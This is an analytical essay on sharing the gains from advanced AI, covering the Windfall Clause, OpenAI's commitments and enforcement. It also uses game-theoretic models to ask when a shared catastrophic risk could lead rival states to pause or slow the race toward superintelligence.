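If the loser of a race gets a share of the prize, both sides have less reason to neglect safety to win. When a prize is worth 100 and the winner takes everything, winning is worth 100 more than losing. If the winner has to give the loser 30, the winner keeps 70 and the difference falls to 40. This difference also matters in a formal model of racing states. OpenAI promises in its charter to help a competitor that is about to succeed. That promise would be easier to keep if OpenAI expected a fair share of the gains whoever won.

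This argument requires racing to be dangerous, but the danger does not have to reach everyone. Two racers who risked only their own lives would still benefit from slowing down. If the danger does reach everyone, bystanders also have a reason to care whether the racers slow down, and perhaps to help pay for the slowdown.

The argument is much stronger for sharing with rivals than for sharing with everybody. Giving 30% of the gains to the poorest billion people would do a lot of good, but a rival that received none of it would still have a strong reason to race. Money may also fail to reassure a government that is racing because it fears conquest.

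#### Arguments that do not mention danger

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base their case for sharing AI's benefits with everyone on human rights, the duty to help others, the luck of where someone is born, the contributions of many generations to human knowledge, and injustices in the global economy. None of these arguments relies on shared risk. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also contrast two ways of handling a life-saving invention. The Chamberlen family of London kept obstetric forceps secret for over a century to protect their business, while mothers and babies died in difficult births. In 1959, Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

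Some arguments for sharing the benefits of AI have limits. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes a right to share in scientific advancement, but an argument from basic needs stops applying once people have enough food, shelter and medicine, so it would not entitle anyone to an equal share of a vast fortune. The argument from accumulated knowledge goes beyond basic needs, and it suits generative AI particularly well. *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that the value of these systems comes partly from training data that people spent centuries producing.

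### Money, access, computing power and a say

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that AI companies and their governments could share: the financial proceeds, access to AI systems, and the resources for developing AI, such as computing power and data. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh separate a say in decisions from material benefit, because people can become richer through a technology without having any control over it.

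| What people share | Example | How the giver could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A company pays part of its profits into a global fund | Stop paying |
| Access to models | People abroad use a system free of charge | Switch it off, raise the price or offer a worse version |
| Computing power | A country receives chips for its own data centre | Refuse repairs and newer chips |
| A say in decisions | Countries outside the lead vote on safety rules | Ignore the vote |

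Money is the most flexible benefit to share. A Kenyan farmer could spend it on fertiliser or school fees, whereas a personal AGI would be useless without a phone and a connection. According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, two billion people have no internet access. But money does little to help a country build AI in its own languages or stop depending on foreign suppliers, so a country with those goals may care more about computing power.

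Access is cheaper to provide, and companies already have a commercial reason to provide it. Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries can use the leading chatbots, so markets may spread some benefits without any special scheme. But according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), companies may restrict deep access to their models to stop competitors from copying them, which could prevent outsiders from developing valuable uses that don't interest the companies.

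A say in decisions is the only one of the four that could directly reduce the danger. A country with a vote on safety rules could demand more testing before anyone trained a superintelligence, while a country that only received money would be as exposed as before. The arguments about consent therefore support sharing decisions, and the argument about poverty supports sharing money. Anyone who accepts both should want more from a company than free access.

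### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause*, a full report by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), sets out the most detailed plan for sharing money. Under such a clause, a company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. The report uses 1% of the world's economic output as a rough threshold for a windfall.

The amount owed would rise in brackets, like income tax. In the illustrative version, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. In 2018, Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco was the only company in the second bracket, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third.

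Here is what a company would owe if its profits were 2% of world output:

| Part of the profits | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% of world output | 0% | 0 |
| Next 0.9% | 1% | 0.009% of world output |
| Last 1% | 20% | 0.2% of world output |
| All 2% | About 10% overall | 0.209% of world output |

If world output were $100 trillion, the company would earn $2 trillion, give away $209 billion and keep almost $1.8 trillion before tax. Divided equally among 8.2 billion people, the donation would be about $25 each per year. If it went only to the roughly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would receive about $300 a year, over a quarter of the income of someone living on $3 a day.

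One argument for sharing is that it helps the very poor, and payments of this size could make a big difference to them. Another is that people should be compensated for bearing a risk, and for that the payments would be tiny. If a person wants $10,000 to accept a 1% chance of death, $25 compensates them for a chance of one in 40,000, and forty years of payments would cover only one in 1,000. Anyone who thinks the risk from superintelligence is several per cent would need a far more generous clause.

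#### Why a company might sign

Committing early to share a windfall is cheap because the windfall is unlikely and distant. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, of which it would owe $488 billion annually. They estimate the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, discounting future payments by multiplying them by 0.9 for each year. For comparison, the largest corporate donor in 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave roughly $414 million that year. The more usual discounting method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives an expected cost of nearly $1.1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

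They also expect a signatory to find it easier to recruit idealistic researchers and to avoid hostile regulation. Foreign governments might be less inclined to seize the company's assets if their own people stood to gain from its success.

American law generally lets directors make donations that they reasonably think will benefit the company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company made it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable for a company recently valued at $100 million but eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion.

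O'Keefe and colleagues concede in the 2019 paper that taxing the profits might be better overall. But a willing company can adopt the clause without the political majority that a tax requires. Governments also spend most of their tax revenue at home, whereas money from the clause could go wherever it would do the most good.

#### Who would control the donations

The effect on racing depends heavily on who would spend the money. The forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* considers a chief executive who owns 10% of a company. Without the clause, the executive gets 10% of the profits. If the company has to donate half its profits and the executive chooses the recipients, the executive keeps 5% and directs another 50% to favourite causes. An executive with strong political opinions might then want to win even more, especially if a rival with opposite opinions would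 otherwise control the money.

The post suggests that companies agree on the recipients in advance. If every company had to pay the same fund, it would matter less which of them won. A commenter objected that the original report already proposed trusts outside the company's control. The reply was that no company was known to have set up a legally binding trust, and that management would probably have a lot of influence over the design.

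Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes an attempt to create such a body. The trust would hold its assets on behalf of all humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest people first, gradually raising the minimum that anyone lives on. Its founders still have to decide how to govern it and distribute the money.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

More recent proposals often use benefits as a reward for accepting safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources could persuade countries that are not leading in AI to join a safety treaty. It also discusses a certification scheme in which members would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

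Sharing benefits as a bargain gives the most to the countries whose cooperation is most useful, whereas compensation is due to everyone exposed to the risk, whatever their government does. A small country with no chips or AI companies has little to trade, though its people are as exposed as anyone else.

Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with safe and useful measures, such as paying for basic digital infrastructure and for AI tools that serve public health or education. They would leave more ambitious schemes to an international forum that includes poorer countries. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn that AI's present course could exclude billions of people, and look for ways to widen access safely. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) calls for development funds run through the United Nations, the World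 Bank and regional banks, and for countries to coordinate how they manage computing power, chips, data and algorithms.

OpenAI's proposals have focused mostly on the United States. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that the company had proposed a public wealth fund in April. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would include citizens who own no shares. The Decoder noted the American focus of OpenAI's document, although the company wrote that the solutions "must ultimately be global".

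Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to a public fund. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, which discusses a Financial Times report of the plan, calls it a bad bargain with perverse incentives. A government that owned shares in AI companies would profit from the businesses it was supposed to restrain. The amounts are also modest, since 5% of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion, or about $145 for each American. Dividing the same sum among everyone in the world would give each person about $6, but a fund for American citizens would pay nothing to people in other countries.

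### Whether anyone could enforce the promise

A promise to benefit humanity is hard to enforce because humanity can't sue. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the clause a contract between the company and a specific organisation, which would receive the money and could sue for it. The contract would cover subsidiaries, so the company could not hide profits in them. If the company sold its AI to another company that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. Small payments before any windfall would make it harder to claim later that the promise was never serious.

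General commitments are easier to escape. In 2019, OpenAI capped its investors' returns and promised any excess to its non-profit parent. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this arrangement as a precedent, but the company dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, found that the charter survived, including the promise to help a competitor, but that the non-profit lost its right to govern AGI once somebody develops it.

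OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider the public good as well as profit. Before the change, Tech Policy Press argued that requiring directors to consider the mission is weaker than requiring them to put it first, as OpenAI's rules then did. Ebrahim, another critic, quoted in Fortune, expects the boards to be hard to hold accountable for safety because the new mission statements do not mention safety.

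Handing over property now is more reliable than promising money later. Before the restructuring, OpenAI announced that its non-profit would receive a stake worth over $100 billion, a larger and firmer commitment than most companies have made. But the non-profit decides how to spend it, and no one outside it has a right to any particular share.

All of these safeguards depend on courts and governments that are stronger than the company. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a contract might offer very little protection, because nobody could force the owner to honour it. Sharing is easiest to enforce when AI makes companies very rich without making them more powerful than states.

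### Whether sharing would discourage investment

Companies may invest less if they have to give away part of what they earn. Suppose a company can spend $1 trillion on a project with a 55% chance of a single $2 trillion profit. Without the Windfall Clause, it expects to gain $100 billion. If it has to give away $209 billion of the profit under the clause, it expects to lose about $15 billion, so it abandons the project. Competitors that had not signed might go ahead.

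O'Keefe and colleagues designed the brackets so that a company always keeps part of each extra dollar of profit, but their calculation leaves out ordinary taxes. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* points out that the clause applies to profits before tax, so a heavy tax and the clause could together take more than 100% of that dollar. Applying the clause to profits after tax, or capping the combined burden, could fix this.

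If a levy on profits reduced investment, the harm would depend on what the company was going to build. Patients would suffer if the project was a cancer drug. But a company building a superintelligence that endangered everyone was probably too eager to build it, because it was ignoring most of the possible harm, so discouraging it could be an advantage. However, the levy would fall on careful and careless companies alike, so it would not reward a company for making its system safer.

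### Dependence on the giver

Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries might use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones into policies against their own interests. A government whose hospitals and schools ran on an American or Chinese system would hesitate to vote against that country, even without an explicit threat.

Voluntary giving also lets the giver choose the recipient. O'Keefe and colleagues describe how Union Minière, a mining company, made huge profits selling uranium from the Belgian Congo for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, partly to avoid criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor refused because accepting would draw attention to the size of the profits. The Congolese had no say in the offer or the refusal.

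Irrevocable payments to an independent fund would reduce this dependence, as would letting recipients choose among suppliers. Poor countries could also gain some protection by negotiating together. But if only one or two countries can build superintelligence, everyone else may have to accept their terms, including a ban on anyone else ever building it.

### Sharing the benefits without spreading the danger

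Some ways of sharing benefits would make disasters more likely. Dennis and colleagues note that wider access could put dangerous capabilities in more hands or intensify competition between developers. A model that can help a doctor in Nairobi design a treatment might help somebody else design a pathogen. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut people off, but it cannot take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

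Sharing computing power creates another danger, because it can increase the number of actors able to build a superintelligence. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will take a reckless step, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Giving each region its own frontier laboratory might be fair, but it could make everyone less safe, including the people it was meant to help.

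Money is the safest thing to share, although a government could spend it on chips. Finished products are also fairly safe, since a country can benefit from a malaria vaccine without having the AI that designed it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes an international body that would give members access to safe technology if they accepted rules such as limits on military AI. This could widen access without giving every member the means to build the most dangerous systems. It would also preserve the leaders' monopoly on those systems, which makes sharing safer but leaves other members less independent.

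### When everyone bears the risk and a few countries collect the gains

Many people outside the United States and China could fairly complain that they face the same danger as Americans and Chinese but would get much less in return. Shareholders and governments in the leading countries would receive most of the profits. Poor countries might even become poorer. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research suggesting that new technologies weaken the advantage of cheap labour, which many countries have used to industrialise. If machines in rich countries could make clothes more cheaply than workers in Nairobi, Kenya could lose that way of becoming richer.

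The complaint is less convincing if it assumes that profits are the only gains. Volvo earned no royalties from rivals on its seat belt, but the design made drivers everywhere safer. A superintelligence that discovered a cheap cure for malaria would help Kenya far more than California, whoever owned the company that built it. Competition could also drive prices down and leave most of the value with users.

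But cures and low prices are not guaranteed. A monopolist could charge high prices, keep the most useful abilities to itself, or refuse to sell to countries it disliked. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) observes that rivalry between the United States and China already influences how AI's benefits spread. A poor country may therefore receive help because it is a useful ally, while an equally poor neighbour gets nothing.

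Even dividing the gains fairly would answer only part of the complaint, because people would still bear the risk. A farmer who would receive $300 a year if all went well might prefer to give up the money for a lower chance of extinction. Developers can't learn that by deciding among themselves how much to share.

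## Whether a shared danger gives rival states reason to cooperate

If a superintelligence escaped control, the United States and China would both be among the victims. Neither wants that, but they still may not slow down, because each government controls only its own policy, and its best policy may depend on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematics of such decisions, can help work out how bad the shared danger must be before restraint is in a state's own interest.

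### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians at the research institute RAND devised in 1950. In the standard story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep quiet than if they both betray.

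Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a similar game about AGI. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them will get AGI first. Their chances are equal if they choose the same pace, but a country that accelerates alone is more likely to win. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by the same amount, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

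Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that gets it first and 20 to the other, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of being first. Accelerating alone then raises its expected prize from 60 to 80. If the shared cost is 10, the payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's payoff before Country 2's:

| Shared cost of 10 | Country 2 keeps a normal pace | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
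| Country 1 keeps a normal pace | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Whatever Country 2 does, Country 1 gets more by accelerating: 70 instead of 60, or 50 instead of 30. Country 2 is in the same position, so both accelerate and get 50, although they could have had 60 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising the shared cost to 30 changes the game:

| Shared cost of 30 | Country 2 keeps a normal pace | Country 2 accelerates |
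|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps a normal pace | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Country 1 should now keep a normal pace if Country 2 does, because 60 is better than 50. But it should still accelerate if Country 2 does, because 30 is better than 10. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to race.

The game changes when the shared harm exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A and B are the values of coming first and second, and x is the chance that a country at a normal pace beats one that accelerates. In the example, this threshold is 0.25 × 80, or 20. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, similarly suggests that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

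A larger shared harm also means the countries need less trust in each other. When the harm is 30, a country that holds back gains 10 if its rival does the same and loses 20 if the rival accelerates. It should therefore hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least two-thirds likely to do so. In this example, the required probability is 20 divided by the harm, so a harm of 100 would require only 20%. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that an agreement not to build superintelligence could work even if verification were far from perfect.

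But if we assume that one reckless country creates as much danger as two, a country that is certain its rival will accelerate should accelerate too, however great the danger. Doing so adds no danger and improves its chance of coming first.

### How bad a disaster must be compared with defeat

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* separates the chance of disaster from its severity. Let W be the gain from winning, D the loss from disaster, and p the chance that the winner loses control, and let a world without superintelligence have a value of 0. If the rival holds back, building superintelligence is worth (1 − p)W − pD. When p is greater than W/(W + D), this value is negative, so it makes sense to hold back too.

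The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That is correct if the loss from disaster equals the gain from winning. If the loss is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to favour restraint. One commenter replied that a leader who hoped to escape ageing might value winning far more than the post assumed, and so accept a higher chance of disaster.

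Some governments might also consider defeat as bad as extinction. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States doesn't. It regards both Chinese domination and loss of control as the worst possible outcome, so it builds, because a 10% chance of that outcome is better than a 20% chance. If an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back.

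The choice looks different to Kenyans. Chinese domination may be little worse for them than American domination, and both are presumably much better than extinction. Kenyans are safer if the United States holds back, even without an agreement, unless China is more than 50% likely to lose control of its own system.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma because they count the dangers of war and domestic tyranny as well as loss of control. They think a "non-negligible" chance of these harms is enough to make it one, but it is not always enough. If a government thinks victory is as good as defeat is bad, and extinction is no worse than defeat, the combined chance of disaster must be above 50% under the forum post's formula. Shared danger has much more influence on governments that think extinction would be worse than defeat.

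### How competition makes racers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

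Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
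| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

Teams are safer when they know nobody's capability, because they can't tell whether taking a risk would help. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and two teams that know they are close have reason to skimp on safety to get ahead of each other. More competitors can raise the risk, and five teams that know nobody's capability would have a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between teams reduces the 42% in the table to 23%.

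This model explains why competitors neglect safety, but it is less useful for judging whether a shared danger can stop a race. In the model, disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, and the teams choose separately and cannot make an agreement.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a model of a race, so the state with the higher score doesn't always win. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because neglecting safety a little can change the result. In the early stages of research, when nobody knows what will work, neglecting safety gains a state much less.

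They also found that knowing a rival's capability can help. States that discover they are far apart in capability have less reason to compete, while states that discover they are close may cut back drastically on safety. Openness is therefore safer than secrecy in most races but more dangerous in very decisive ones.

One historical example is the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans responded by building missiles rapidly. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to their 40. Better information might have prevented that race. But accurate information can also speed up a race. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they hurried to catch up.

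The danger is greater when the loser also tests the technology. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, because the other may cause a disaster anyway, so the shared danger makes both less careful.

### A model of a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium, an agreed halt to developing superintelligence, would be in each state's own interest. Two states each choose whether to pause or race. Their model uses five quantities:

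| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: how far ahead the stronger state is | 0 |
| W | Winner's advantage: how much better off the state that reaches superintelligence first would be than the loser | 1 |
| C | Cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, where a safe win is worth 1 | Varies |
| σ | Technological uncertainty: how much luck affects who wins | 0.1 |
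| s | Safety level | 1 when pausing, 0.85 when racing |

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. When W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat. If C is 0, a government thinks extinction is no worse than losing. If C is 2, the drop from defeat to catastrophe is twice the drop from victory to defeat.

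The expected payoff for state i, whose rival is state j, is:

EU(i) = P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of catastrophe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence causes a catastrophe for both states. If a pausing state wins, there is no danger.

#### Working out the thresholds

When both states choose the same policy, the stronger one wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% if they are equally capable. Racing against a state that pauses gives a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ = 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. A racing state therefore beats an equally capable pausing state with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 81.8%.

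Suppose your rival pauses and the winner's advantage is 1. If you pause too, you have an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If you race, your expected payoff is 0.8176 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or 0.695 − 0.1226C. The two are equal when C is about 1.59. Above that, neither state gains by breaking a joint pause. For a state whose chance of winning is P when both choose the same policy, the general condition is:

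C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

Now suppose your rival races. If you pause, you have an 18.2% chance of a safe win, but your rival may win and cause a catastrophe, so your expected payoff is 0.1824 − 0.1226C. If you race as well, it is 0.425 − 0.15C. Without rounding, these are equal when C is about 8.86. Above that, pausing is best whatever the rival does. The general condition is:

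C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Here are a state's payoffs at three different costs:

| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause |

Both thresholds fall if winning matters less or luck matters more:

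| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Joint pause becomes stable | Pausing becomes best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C = 1.59 | C = 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C = 0.81 | C = 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C = 0.76 | C = 2.16 |

A winner's advantage of 0.7 means that losing safely is worth 30% as much as winning. For example, the loser might be able to buy useful products from the winner and not fear conquest. More uncertainty makes a pause easier because racing brings a less reliable advantage.

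#### The four outcomes

Roussel and colleagues call the outcome "Preemption" when the only stable result is that both states race, "Trust" when mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable (the trust dilemma), and "Safe Harmony" when both states pause without needing to trust each other. If the states are equally capable, these outcomes correspond to the costs of 1, 3 and 10 in the payoff table.

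The remaining outcome, "Subversion", occurs only when one state has a clear lead. The leader pauses, but the weaker state sees a chance to overtake it and races. Suppose the capability gap is 0.2, which gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both states choose the same policy. If the weaker state races alone, its own chance rises from 12% to 38%. The leader still prefers to pause if C is above 1.35, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The weaker state prefers to race unless C is above 3.56. Subversion therefore occurs when C is between these two values.

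A weaker state won't always use a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of such technologies, found that if rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind holds off unless it catches up. The leader may also be able to encourage restraint by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the weaker state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. In some circumstances, both states would keep such a pact without being forced to.

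### How much the numbers depend on the assumptions

Two of the people who wrote the moratorium paper, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence. The thresholds follow from the payoff function, but other people might choose a different function or put different numbers in it.

#### The 15% risk

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk after looking at surveys of AI researchers. They cite how many respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, and an earlier survey's estimate of a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

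These figures don't measure how dangerous a race would be compared with a pause. They are shares of respondents, not probabilities of disaster, and the surveys were about AI in general. The model assumes that racing adds 15 percentage points of risk and that pausing removes all of it.

In the model, the 15% risk also determines how much faster a racing state goes, so lowering it to 5% makes a race safer but gives the racer a smaller boost. The table shows results when the boost changes with the risk, as in the model, and when it stays at 1.5. In both cases, the winner's advantage is 1 and the states are equally capable.

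| Risk from racing | Joint pause stable, boost changes | Pausing always best, boost changes | Joint pause stable, boost fixed | Pausing always best, boost fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | C = 2.93 | C = 5.16 | C = 6.77 | C = 32.08 |
| 15% | C = 1.59 | C = 8.86 | C = 1.59 | C = 8.86 |
| 30% | C = 0.58 | C = 21.27 | C = 0.29 | C = 3.06 |

In both versions, a lower risk makes a joint pause harder to sustain. But the thresholds change a lot, so 1.59 is better understood as the result of one example than as a real-world estimate. To keep to a joint pause, a government that thinks racing adds a 5% risk and would gain it just as much speed would need to consider catastrophe almost seven times as bad as a safe win is good.

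#### A pausing state can still win

In this model, two states that pause each still have an even chance of winning, and one of them eventually builds a safe superintelligence. That sounds more like careful development than a moratorium, since neither state would win during a real halt.

Suppose instead that a state has no chance of winning while it pauses. If its rival races, pausing is worth −0.15C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C. The expected loss from catastrophe, 0.15C, is the same in both cases, so racing is better by 0.425 however bad the catastrophe would be, and Safe Harmony would disappear.

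A joint pause could still be stable. A state that values the present situation at 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory, would prefer a joint pause to racing alone when C is above about 2.33. The pause would then depend entirely on each state believing that the other would keep to it.

### When a rival is certain to go ahead

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, generalizes this objection. Once a state is sure that its rival will deploy a dangerous AGI, it faces the danger whether or not it deploys first, so the danger cancels out when the state compares the two options.

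For example, an AGI might be worth 100 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other, cost 10 to deploy, and have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000. A country that deploys it expects to lose 75 (85 − 150 − 10 = −75). If its rival deploys it instead, the country expects to lose 150. It therefore deploys first, although both countries would be better off if neither did. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, both expected losses would be far larger, but the difference between them would still be 75.

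This gets worse when each country believes it is more careful than its rival. If each thinks it has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe and its rival a 20% chance, each expects to lose 20 by deploying first and 200 by letting the rival deploy first. Part of the difference is what Tan calls a "saviour premium", the benefit of keeping a dangerous technology from a less careful rival. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the governments most afraid of a disaster could be the most eager to race.

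This is a strong objection to relying on fear alone. But it assumes that the rival will deploy the AGI anyway, which an agreement would be meant to prevent. When the rival's decision is uncertain, the size of the danger matters again. In the version of the example where both countries are equally careful, suppose a country thinks its rival will go ahead with probability r. By waiting, it loses 150r on average, so it should wait if r is below 50%. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000, it should wait if r is below 95%.

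The cancellation also depends on one racer being as dangerous as two. If the risk in the moratorium model with a real halt is 15% when one state races and 20% when both do, racing against a racing rival is worth 0.4 − 0.2C and pausing is worth −0.15C. Pausing is then better for a state if C is above 8, even if it is sure to lose the race. Two hurried projects may well be more dangerous than one, because each has less time to test its system and either could make the fatal mistake.

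Tan suggests making countries share the prize, since an equal split would remove the reason to rush. Another suggestion is a deposit that a country would forfeit if it deployed an AGI without independent safety certification. Ideally, the deposit would be twice what a global catastrophe would cost one country, but Tan admits that nobody could afford that. A smaller deposit would still discourage some dangerous deployments.

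A race also lasts for years, which gives states time to react to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a version in which AGI might arrive in any round. If AGI is likely to be many rounds away, and both countries earn more in the meantime from joint restraint than from joint acceleration, they can sustain restraint by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. If they can't react to each other, ordinary profits from better AI products can undermine cooperation. In the example with a shared cost of 30, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country would accelerate if doing so alone earned it more than about 1.1 extra per round from these products. If the chance were 50%, the extra earnings would have to exceed 10 per round.

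### When one government thinks the danger is small

Governments act on their beliefs about the danger, which may be wrong. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a catastrophe is equally bad for both states, and Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same perceptions. Both papers leave disagreement about the danger for future work, but the moratorium model gives some idea of what would happen if states disagreed.

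Suppose the winner's advantage is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.1 for two equally capable states. The worried state puts C at 5, so it wants to pause if its rival does. The doubtful state puts C at 1, which is below the 1.59 needed to pause even when a rival pauses, so it races whatever happens. If the worried state knows this, it races too, because 5 is below the 8.86 needed to pause when a rival races. The world then faces a 15% chance of catastrophe, although the worried state would have paused if its rival had.

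If the worried state put C at 10, it would pause alone. But the doubtful state would then have an 81.8% chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 15% to about 12%. The doubtful state's opinion has this much effect even if it is wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues found something similar when they let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that minds more chooses a lower safety level against a careless rival than against a careful one.

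Governments can also agree on how terrible a catastrophe would be and still disagree about its probability. If one thinks racing carries only a 2% risk, and the speed boost stays at 1.5, it will break a joint pause unless it puts C above about 18. Convincing this government that extinction would be very bad may achieve little, because it probably agrees already. Evidence that the risk is higher than 2% would be more useful.

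Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, and that this makes a moratorium more plausible. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and government action since 2023. But growing concern doesn't show how a government weighs the risk of catastrophe against the risk of losing to a rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours an American lead, argues that governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see how much they could lose by coming second.

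The model can represent his argument. A government might at first put the winner's advantage at 0.5 and C at 0.5, so that C is above the threshold of 0.29 for a stable joint pause. If it then becomes convinced that superintelligence is possible, it might raise the winner's advantage to 1 and C to 1.5. It is now three times as worried about catastrophe, but the threshold has risen to 1.59, so it would break the pause. Greater awareness of superintelligence helps cooperation only if fear of catastrophe grows enough to outweigh the greater fear of defeat.

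A false belief that the other side is unconcerned can be as damaging as real indifference. Two governments that both put C at 5 would each be willing to pause, but each will race if it is convinced that the other puts C at 1. Each therefore needs to know what the other believes, as well as what it is building. A speech about the dangers of AI is weak evidence of a government's beliefs, because an unconcerned government that wanted its rival to slow down would have reason to give the same speech.

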